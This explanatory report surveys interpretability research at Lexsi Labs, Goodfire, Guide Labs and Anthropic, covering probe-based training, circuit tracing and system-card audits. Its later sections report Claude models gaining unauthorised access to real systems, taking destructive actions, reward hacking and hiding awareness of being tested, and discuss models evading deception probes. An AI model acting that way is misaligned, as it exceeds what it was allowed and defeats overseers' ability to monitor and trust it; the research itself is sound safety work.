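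The commercial reasons for the lab are much clearer. Aurionpro's chief executive, Ashish Rai, told investors in May 2026 that the group was building one of the leading research labs for tabular foundation models, with Sankarapu leading the work personally, according to AlphaStreet's *Aurionpro Solutions Ltd (AURIONPRO) Q4 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He promised a stronger Orion model within about eight weeks. Aurionpro was also rebuilding its banking software around AI agents, partly through Lexsi Labs, and investing in "proprietary research including foundation models" for banking and transport. That investment may come to conflict with Lexsi Labs' plan to publish the core components of its platform and earn money from specialised versions, because models tuned to banking are the ones Aurionpro has most reason to keep to itself. Aurionpro's revenue had grown by 20% in the year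 before the call, against a plan of nearly 30%, so the pressure to turn research into sales is unlikely to ease.

The lab still works on interpretability. Seth worked on explainability until mid-2025 and then largely on tabular models until March 2026, when he moved to training language models and AI agents, using interpretability to make them safer. C-Δθ and *Forgetting That Sticks* both date from 2026. In this later work, though, the lab studies a model's internals mainly to produce a model that is cheaper to run or easier to control, which its parent company can also sell.

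## Goodfire and Guide Labs: start-ups that sell interpretability

Goodfire and Guide Labs depend on interpretability alone, unlike Lexsi Labs, which belongs to a group that also sells other products. Goodfire examines and changes models built by others, while Guide Labs trains its own models, which are meant to be explainable from the start.

### Goodfire's aims, money and customers

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. It says its mission is to make it possible to debug AI models and to specify their behaviour precisely, in a way that carries over to new situations. Eric Ho is the chief executive. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, previously led a research team at Google DeepMind.

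In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation. The company was about a year and a half old. B Capital led the round, and Salesforce Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, took part. Anthropic has also backed the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

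Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic, the biology research centre Arc Institute and the biotechnology company Prima Mente as partners. The term could include both paying customers and research collaborators. Goodfire's product is a "model design environment", a platform for examining a model and its training data, changing the model's behaviour and monitoring it in use. The company's own researchers also use it, and the company takes on only a few clients at a time.

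### What "intentional design" means

"Intentional design" is Goodfire's term for using interpretability to control what a model learns during training. Developers usually choose training data and an objective, then watch a few overall measures of progress. They can see that the model has improved but not what it has learned. With intentional design, they might, for example, use the model's activations to decide which training examples to remove or which answers to reward.

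This takes more than a list of features. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, discuss how models represent the days of the week. A sparse autoencoder might list the days as seven unrelated features, although their patterns lie roughly around a circle in the model's activations. A developer who wants to change how the model handles dates needs to change the whole circle, because changing only "Monday" and waiting for "Tuesday" to appear in the training data would be of little use.

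McGrath's main rule is not to fight backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change to improve the training score. A large model has so many weights that training tends to find a way around any obstacle, so developers should make the behaviour they want the easiest way to a good score. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to predict which behaviour will be easiest to learn.

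### Using internal signals to reduce hallucinations

Goodfire's first demonstration concerned hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Training a model to avoid them takes a lot of work because a person or another AI model has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this checking with probes of the model's activations. Earlier research had suggested that activations can hold information that the model does not state, including how doubtful a claim is.

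They had the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 write long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search, then picked out the factual claims and marked which ones the evidence supported.

The researchers then trained two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. In validation tests, the second probe's estimate was higher for a false claim than for a true one 94% of the time.

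When this probe flags a claim, the researchers use a separate prompt to have the model keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's grades, estimate how good the retraction or correction is. That estimate is the main part of the reward, and it is multiplied by two scores, for readability and for staying on topic, which the original Gemma assigns by reading the text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights over 360 steps to increase the reward. Because retracting is easier than correcting, the researchers also push the model towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

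In use, the system generates 32 responses to each flagged claim, takes a majority vote on whether to retract or correct it, and picks the response the probes score highest. It inserts this response into the answer before the model writes the next part.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections, which made the model more careful in the rest of its answer, and 13 from resolving the flagged claims. The reduction was 31% without the insertions, and an untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections did about as well. Goodfire credits "interpretability-informed training" with cutting hallucinations by half, but this overstates the effect of the training, because much of the improvement came from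 monitoring the model while it writes.

Many errors still got through. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the system corrected 22% of those and properly retracted another 36%. So out of every 100 hallucinations, the system corrected or properly retracted about 32, responded poorly to about 24 that the probes caught, and missed about 44. About 15% of the claims that the probes flagged were not hallucinations.

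The probes look more impressive when compared with other ways of scoring. The researchers asked Gemma to rate possible corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates for each claim, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Computing the rewards with the probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, while the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. That difference would matter to a customer training on millions of answers, even if the probes are somewhat less accurate than Gemini.

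The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it did not improve by saying less. Most benchmark scores barely changed, but MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Goodfire's product page *Large Language Models* nevertheless advertises the result as having "no degradation on performance benchmarks". Gemini labelled the probes' training data and also graded the final results, so any consistent mistake in its judgement would affect both. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

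### Could this teach a model to hide?

If developers penalise a model during training whenever a deception probe responds, the model can avoid the penalty by being honest or by representing deception in a form the probe misses. The second outcome is worse than not training against the probe, because the developers lose their detector and may believe they have solved the problem. Cognitive Revolution mentions OpenAI's research on "obfuscated reward hacking" as one reason to take this risk seriously.

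Goodfire's main reply is that the probes supplying the reward run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. This means that only a change in the text can raise the score. If the probes ran on the model being trained, training could raise the score by changing the model's activations without changing its text.

Balsam and McGrath also agree that the techniques are immature and probably should not yet be used on frontier models. They argue that researchers should explore every promising route to control because AI is advancing so quickly.

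Even with the copy frozen, a model can still learn to write text that misleads it, such as a confident correction with invented details. The readability and relevance scores might not detect this.

The experiment showed little sign of such cheating. Gemini, which could search the web, judged that the trained model's corrections and retractions improved during training. If the model had mainly learned to fool the probes, Gemini should have found no improvement, unless the same tricks fooled it too. The reward probes also picked equally good responses when applied to the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, although the researchers tested this on only one training run.

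But the experiment did not test the hardest case, the one that worries critics, in which the model is penalised for setting off the hallucination detector. The reward came from the probes that grade corrections, and Prasad and colleagues note that they never trained directly for or against the detection probes. The main results also include no run in which the reward probes read the model being trained instead of the frozen copy, so they cannot show how much the frozen copy helped.

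Prasad and colleagues say that further training might eventually make evasion easier than honest improvement. Hallucination is also a relatively mild test, because a model that gets a date wrong usually gains nothing by hiding the error. A more convincing experiment would penalise a model for setting off a deception detector, using a frozen copy in only some runs. It would train the model for much longer and then check for deception with evidence that played no part in the reward. Until someone runs this experiment, the frozen copy is a reasonable precaution, but its value against dangerous behaviour is unknown.

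### Tracing unwanted behaviour to training data

Probes can also guide training without supplying a reward. In a second Goodfire study, researchers used them to find harmful behaviour that emerged during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also used them to identify the training examples responsible. Goodfire reports that removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63% without hurting performance, and that leaving out whole data sources the method identified as problematic reduced it by 84%.

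The objection about hiding applies less to this approach. The probe selects the training data, but the model is not rewarded for a good probe score, so it is under no direct pressure to evade the probe. Some harmful examples may still get past the probe.

Retraining also gives stronger evidence than a probe's score alone, because it tests whether the examples contributed to the behaviour. To confirm the result, another group would need to repeat it and compare it with removing the same number of examples at random. The group would also need to try other behaviours and check which useful abilities the larger cut removes, because Goodfire's statement about unharmed performance refers to the 63% result. Outsiders have a good chance of doing this because they can use the same materials as Goodfire. Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, describes how Goodfire used Ai2's fully open post-training data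 and tools to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire also uses interpretability to look for scientific knowledge inside specialised models. Another company, Prima Mente, built a model that predicts Alzheimer's diagnoses from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. When the two companies examined the model, they found that it relied on the length of these fragments. Goodfire calls fragment length a new class of biomarkers, and the discovery the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large general model trained on broad data.

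The claim that the model relies on fragment length needs different evidence from the claim that fragment length is a sign of Alzheimer's disease. Researchers could confirm the first by altering only the lengths in the model's input and seeing whether the predictions change as expected. Testing the second requires blood samples from new patients at other hospitals and from healthy people of the same age. The way a laboratory stores and processes blood could also affect the fragments, so the model might have learned a difference between laboratories instead of between patients. Interpretability would still be useful in that case, because it would have exposed the mistake, but Goodfire would not have found a biomarker.

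### Guide Labs: explanations as part of the model

Guide Labs argues that explanations added after training are often unrelated to how a model reached its answer, so it wants to change the training process instead. It gives the example of a loan officer who needs to check whether a language model relies on a legally protected characteristic such as race or gender. The company has raised $9.3 million in a seed round led by Initialized Capital. Its team previously built image generators and protein models around concepts that people can recognise.

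*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's main model, Steerling-8B. An automated system first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word) with over 33,000 concepts. Each label applies to a short passage and doesn't identify which word in it expresses the concept.

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. Most of it is an ordinary transformer, the standard kind of network for language models, though it learns by filling in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Just before the output, a "concept module" splits the transformer's activation $h$ into three parts:

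$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is the sum of the labelled concepts' patterns, each weighted by how strongly the concept is present. The second, $\hat{u}$, is the same sum for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learned on its own. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the concepts don't capture. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active for each token.

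The model then scores every possible token $y$ by comparing the activation with a list of weights for that token, $W_y$. This step only multiplies and adds, so the score splits into the same three parts:

$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \; + \; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \; + \; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

In an invented example, the model writes "declined" in a letter about a loan. A "credit risk" concept would add 5 points to the word's score at full strength, but its strength here is 0.8, so it adds 4. A "formal letters" concept adds 1, the unlabelled concepts add 3 and the remainder adds 1. The total is 9, and a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed.

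The sum is exact for any set of concepts, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts don't account for. How good the explanation is depends on the concepts and how much of the score they cover. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but this includes unlabelled concepts. In the loan example, the same measure gives 8 out of 9, or 89%, although labelled concepts account for only 5 out of 9, or 56%. An AI judge rated how well each concept's label matched the words most closely tied to the concept, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

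The module shows the loan officer how "credit risk" affected the word "declined", but not how the transformer arrived at that concept's strength of 0.8. Information about race could have influenced that number earlier in the network, or it could be present in an unlabelled concept. Training discourages the labelled and unlabelled parts from carrying the same information, but the penalty measures only linear relationships between them.

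Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients, the method that beat DLBacktrace in Lexsi Labs' text experiment, to connect its output to the prompt. Masked words appeared throughout its training, so a mask is a more natural blank input for this method than is available for most language models.

Its link to training data is much weaker. The system averages the model's internal numbers over a passage of output, converts the result into a form a separate search index can use, and retrieves the most similar training passages. Madsen and colleagues call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". A training passage that resembles the output may have had no effect on it. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model without that passage, as Goodfire did with the examples its probes had selected.

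### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, all trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table shows the average score over seven tests, along with the scores on one test of common sense and one of school mathematics.

| Model | Average | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 83.8 | 67.5 |
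| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 81.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 79.1 | 48.7 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 70.3 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 75.4 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 76.0 | 13.1 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the six other models' average of 57.8 and nearly 16 points below the best model. Its lead over the two weakest models comes mostly from mathematics, which Guide Labs emphasised late in training. These differences do not show how much interpretability itself affects performance, because the models also differ in their data, computing power and design.

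A cleaner test compared pairs of smaller models trained with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. This is plausible, since the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. However, the module's large share of the smallest models also handicaps them, which makes the larger models with the module appear to improve faster. All the paired models were much smaller than Steerling-8B, so the module's effect on Steerling-8B's performance remains an estimate.

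The evidence of a trade-off is clearer inside the module. Without the remainder $\varepsilon$, every prediction would have to pass through the concepts. Guide Labs tried this, but performance dropped enough that the company kept the remainder.

The module also lets users steer the model by strengthening a concept directly. One test combines how strongly the concept appears with how well the text reads, for a maximum score of 2. After the main training run, steering scored 1.020, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.156. Extra training raised the steering score to 1.148, still no better than the earlier prompting score.

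*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes another use of the concept scores. Its experiment put ten examples of step-by-step answers before medical questions and tracked which concepts changed as Steerling-8B became more overconfident. Users can track concepts this way without first training a sparse autoencoder. But a customer has to adopt Guide Labs' model to get these explanations, even if a stronger model is available elsewhere. Goodfire can work on the model a customer already has if the customer gives it access to the model's internals.

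### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

That need for access makes Goodfire's ownership important to its customers. The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its valuation in February. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches over the summer, inside and outside the company.

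According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or a partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire. OpenAI announced something closer to a partnership on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

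A sale to OpenAI would have given Goodfire's researchers large amounts of computing power and lasting access to frontier models, so they could have tested whether methods developed on Gemma work on much more capable systems. OpenAI would also have gained a say in which results to publish and when to use intentional design on those systems, a step that Balsam and McGrath consider premature.

The sale would have made one of other developers' suppliers part of a competitor. Goodfire's work can require access to a model's weights, activations and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. OpenAI could have promised to keep customers' information separate, but a rival would have had little reason to take the risk. Hospitals and biology institutes compete less directly with OpenAI, but Goodfire's researchers might have had less time for them. Anthropic, as an investor in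 Goodfire, could have profited from the sale while a competitor took over the company.

Even the possibility of a sale can affect Goodfire's independence. Goodfire is now assessing a company that considered buying it at a price that would have given its investors a large return. A harsh assessment could make a future offer less likely. Because Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, its directors can weigh its public purpose against such an offer, but they are not required to turn it down.

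## Anthropic: interpretability and alignment teams inside a frontier developer

Researchers at Anthropic study the Claude models, which their company trains, and can examine them before release, whereas Goodfire needs a customer's permission to look inside a frontier model. Anthropic has long argued that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. The argument is plausible, and it also serves Anthropic's financial interests, because the company earns its money from those systems.

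### Two teams with overlapping work

The interpretability team wants to explain why language models behave as they do. According to Anthropic, the team uses those explanations to find problems that are hard to see from outside the model, such as stated reasoning that differs from what the model is actually doing.

The alignment team has two main tasks, which Anthropic's *Alignment* calls "alignment training" and "evaluation and oversight". For the first, researchers develop methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and decide what character the assistant should have. For the second, they test whether the models stay honest and harmless in many circumstances, and they work on the safeguards around the models.

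Roughly, the alignment team shapes and tests models' behaviour, and the interpretability team explains it. In practice their work overlaps. For example, both teams investigated why Claude models broke into real computer systems in 2026.

### Building a replacement model

The interpretability team's best-known method is circuit tracing, which is meant to show how a model computes with its features, whereas a sparse autoencoder only lists them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a more readable substitute for the model, use it to map the computation behind one answer, and then test the map on the original model.

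Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between word positions, and a feed-forward block. The substitute keeps the attention and replaces the feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, so its features replace a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activation it receives.

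"Cross-layer" means that each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

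JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for active features. For feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where λ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs little more than a fairly strong one. This weakens the incentive to understate a feature's strength, which the simpler penalty creates.

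The substitute only roughly reproduces the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues tested it on a small 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average text, because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's transcoder.

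### Drawing a graph for one prompt

To study a single prompt, the researchers fix the substitute's attention at the original model's pattern and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is off. The error terms guarantee that the substitute produces exactly the same output as the original, so the matching output is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

The researchers next draw an attribution graph, a map of how features affect each other and the output on this prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

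$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives, and the feature becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 3. A "Texas" feature with strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2, a "say a capital" feature with strength 3 and a connection of 1 contributes 3, and an error term contributes 1. The total of 6 is above the threshold, so "say Austin" is active. If someone forces "Texas" from 4 to −4, the graph predicts that "say Austin" will switch off, because the contribution from "Texas" changes from 2 to −2 and the total falls to 2.

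Real graphs are far bigger and can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes but loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand and label each group.

In the last stage, the researchers weaken or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

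### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their introductory example, the model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

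The graph shows both routes. On the longer one, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". The word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital, and these combine with "Texas" to promote "Austin". On the shorter one, "Dallas" connects directly to "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed each group in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

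In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California. They first ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features that represented California. Then they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must use the state as an intermediate step. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that this mechanism is partly specific to states.

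The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is less certain. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports experiments on a toy model whose true computation the researchers knew. The transcoder rewrote chains of several steps as sums of single steps, and the penalty for active features favored this. There was preliminary evidence of similar distortions in real language models, so some of the apparent shortcut could come from the transcoder. The swap test supports the longer route but provides little evidence about the shortcut.

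Lindsey and colleagues also traced a model with a hidden goal, which is closer to the method's intended use. Anthropic had trained this model to exploit known biases in reward models, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for these biases were active in every conversation with a user, even on unrelated subjects, but they influenced the soup answer only weakly. Most of the influence towards chocolate came from features for recipes in general. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The graph showed that the trained bias, though the obvious explanation for the answer, was an incomplete one.

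### How often the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

Attribution graphs often fail to explain part of a model's reasoning because they hold attention patterns fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it picks option B because a feature marks B as correct, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, which happens in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

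Error terms cause another problem. When the researchers asked the model for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, it refused, but they could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who want to misuse a model often disguise their requests this way.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that a familiar name switches off. To explain why the model made up an answer, researchers have to know why those features were off, but they find the features only if they already suspect they are relevant.

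Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. A feature's influence on another feature in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. The researchers usually tested whole groups of features and reported the layer at which the intervention worked best, so their successful tests support the broad outline of a mechanism more than its details.

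Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the method for safety audits. They see "a very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters, and say finding nothing wrong should only slightly increase confidence that a model is safe.

### Looking inside models before release

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and safety tests. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers subjects from cybersecurity to the model's possible welfare. Anthropic added interpretability to these assessments largely because a model may behave well in an ordinary alignment test only because it recognises the test. Such tests often place the model in an invented situation, such as an office where it could blackmail an employee. Anyone reading the model's answers will notice that it suspects a test only if it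 writes this down.

The September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment on this problem. Researchers compared the model's features early and late in post-training as it processed transcripts of alignment tests. Features for fake or suspicious content were among those that had grown most. When the researchers suppressed patterns linked to recognising a test and reran the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of them. Part of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on signs that the situation was artificial. The experiment can't establish how the model would act in a real office, because suppressing a pattern can also disturb the model in other ways.

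Anthropic later expanded this work for Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how researchers again looked for unspoken awareness of being tested and studied the effect of suppressing it. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, lists some of its feature labels, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used such features during training as well as before release. According to *Section 4b*, another summary of the card, an automated system regularly sampled training transcripts and checked them for features linked to deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

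Those labels can be wrong. Researchers usually name a feature after reading examples of text that activate it, and Ameisen and colleagues found that this led to numerous mistakes even in simple addition. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could check the arithmetic label against every possible case, but nobody can do that for "guilt and shame". An active feature with that label is therefore a reason to look more closely, but much weaker evidence about what the model is doing.

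*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer technique meant to replace short labels with whole sentences. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the rebuilt activation as close to the original as possible. Leaving out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

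The researchers used the technique on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although it never wrote this. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

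The descriptions are much easier to read than an attribution graph, but they explain less because they show what an activation seems to contain, not how the model computed it. Training also rewards only accurate rebuilding of the activation, so a description can include false details that don't make the result worse. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

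By June 2026, such analyses were producing some of the more troubling findings in Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that the actions were wrong. The model also sometimes suspected a test without writing this down. According to Digital Applied's (2026) reading of the card, in coding exercises where the risk of reward hacking was high, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% showed the model actively exploiting it. This mostly affected how the model presented its work, and the code itself did not change.

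### The change of priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the interpretability team announced that its goals had changed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had focused on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact, but over the previous year had moved towards work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

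One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Many safety checks depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will have to look for warning signs in the models' activations, so it is urgent to find out how well the available methods can detect them.

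Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test, UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blamed its own security practices and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

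Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did. Its written chain of thought may be incomplete or misleading, so the interpretability team also examines the model's activations and tries to work out which details of the situation influenced its decision. This work makes interpretability more useful but puts the team in an awkward position, because Anthropic is investigating its own product and the findings can affect how customers and governments judge the company.

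The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. This requires understanding generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations.

The team will continue a reduced programme of long-term basic research on how models think and generalise, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms is no longer its main goal. It now also studies models at "different levels of abstraction", which can mean describing a general pattern of reasoning without tracing every feature behind it. One recent project found what Anthropic calls a mental workspace in Claude, a set of internal representations that hold thoughts the model doesn't express in its output.

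There is a good case for this change, since circuit tracing gave useful results on about a quarter of prompts in a small model from 2024, and frontier models have since become far more capable. If Anthropic waits for complete understanding, it could have no useful tools when it needs them. The main argument against the change is that the faster methods are not very reliable either. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the announcement, relays Anthropic's view that monitoring activations is not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard, though it can catch problems that other checks miss.

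Better monitoring may depend on the slower research that the team has scaled back. Researchers need to understand what a detector detects, and why, to know that it will still work on a more capable model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier written of the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. With this change, the team is instead planning for a period in which models are powerful and only partly understood.

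### Tools and training for outside researchers

Anthropic publishes much of what other researchers need to use its methods on open-weight models. The main tool for circuit tracing is circuit-tracer, a free software library. According to PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the library computes an attribution graph, displays it in a web browser and lets users change features to see how the output responds. Users need a model that already has trained transcoders, and training them is the expensive part.

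The library came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays outside researchers to spend several months on a safety project with Anthropic mentors. Michael Hanna, one of the fellows who built it, also co-developed EAP-IG, the technique Lexsi Labs used to find refusal circuits.

The interpretability team also publishes informal updates, sometimes monthly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. This gets ideas out quickly, including small ones that would never become papers, but the results have had little checking.

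The October 2026 update presents a project led by a fellow, Kola Ayonrinde, on the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a model into words. It does this by measuring how small changes to the activations affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in a text. Some positions produce mostly noise. Ayonrinde's version sorts activations into clusters, measures each cluster separately and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, it ignores the noisy ones. It also uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method that Lexsi Labs' DLBacktrace closely resembles. The new version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original did. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code and a demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model, so others can test this claim.

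Anthropic's June 2026 update includes another project by fellows, on sparse autoencoders that average over a whole turn of a conversation. The programme lets outsiders take part in the company's research and gives the company extra researchers. But Anthropic chooses the fellows and supplies the mentors, so the fellows' work is not an independent check on Anthropic's research.

### A replication by Goodfire

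In a more independent test, described in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire's researchers wrote their own version of the graph-building software and trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small. They chose a task whose mechanism other researchers had already largely worked out. The model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with two more digits, which should be greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien showed that certain neurons together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

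The basic figures matched Anthropic's. The transcoder reproduced the original model's next token 59% of the time, with 79 features active on average. The graph also led to relevant features. One of the most influential activated before larger numbers in a sequence, including a date in Roman numerals, and promoted years after about 1712, as the example requires.

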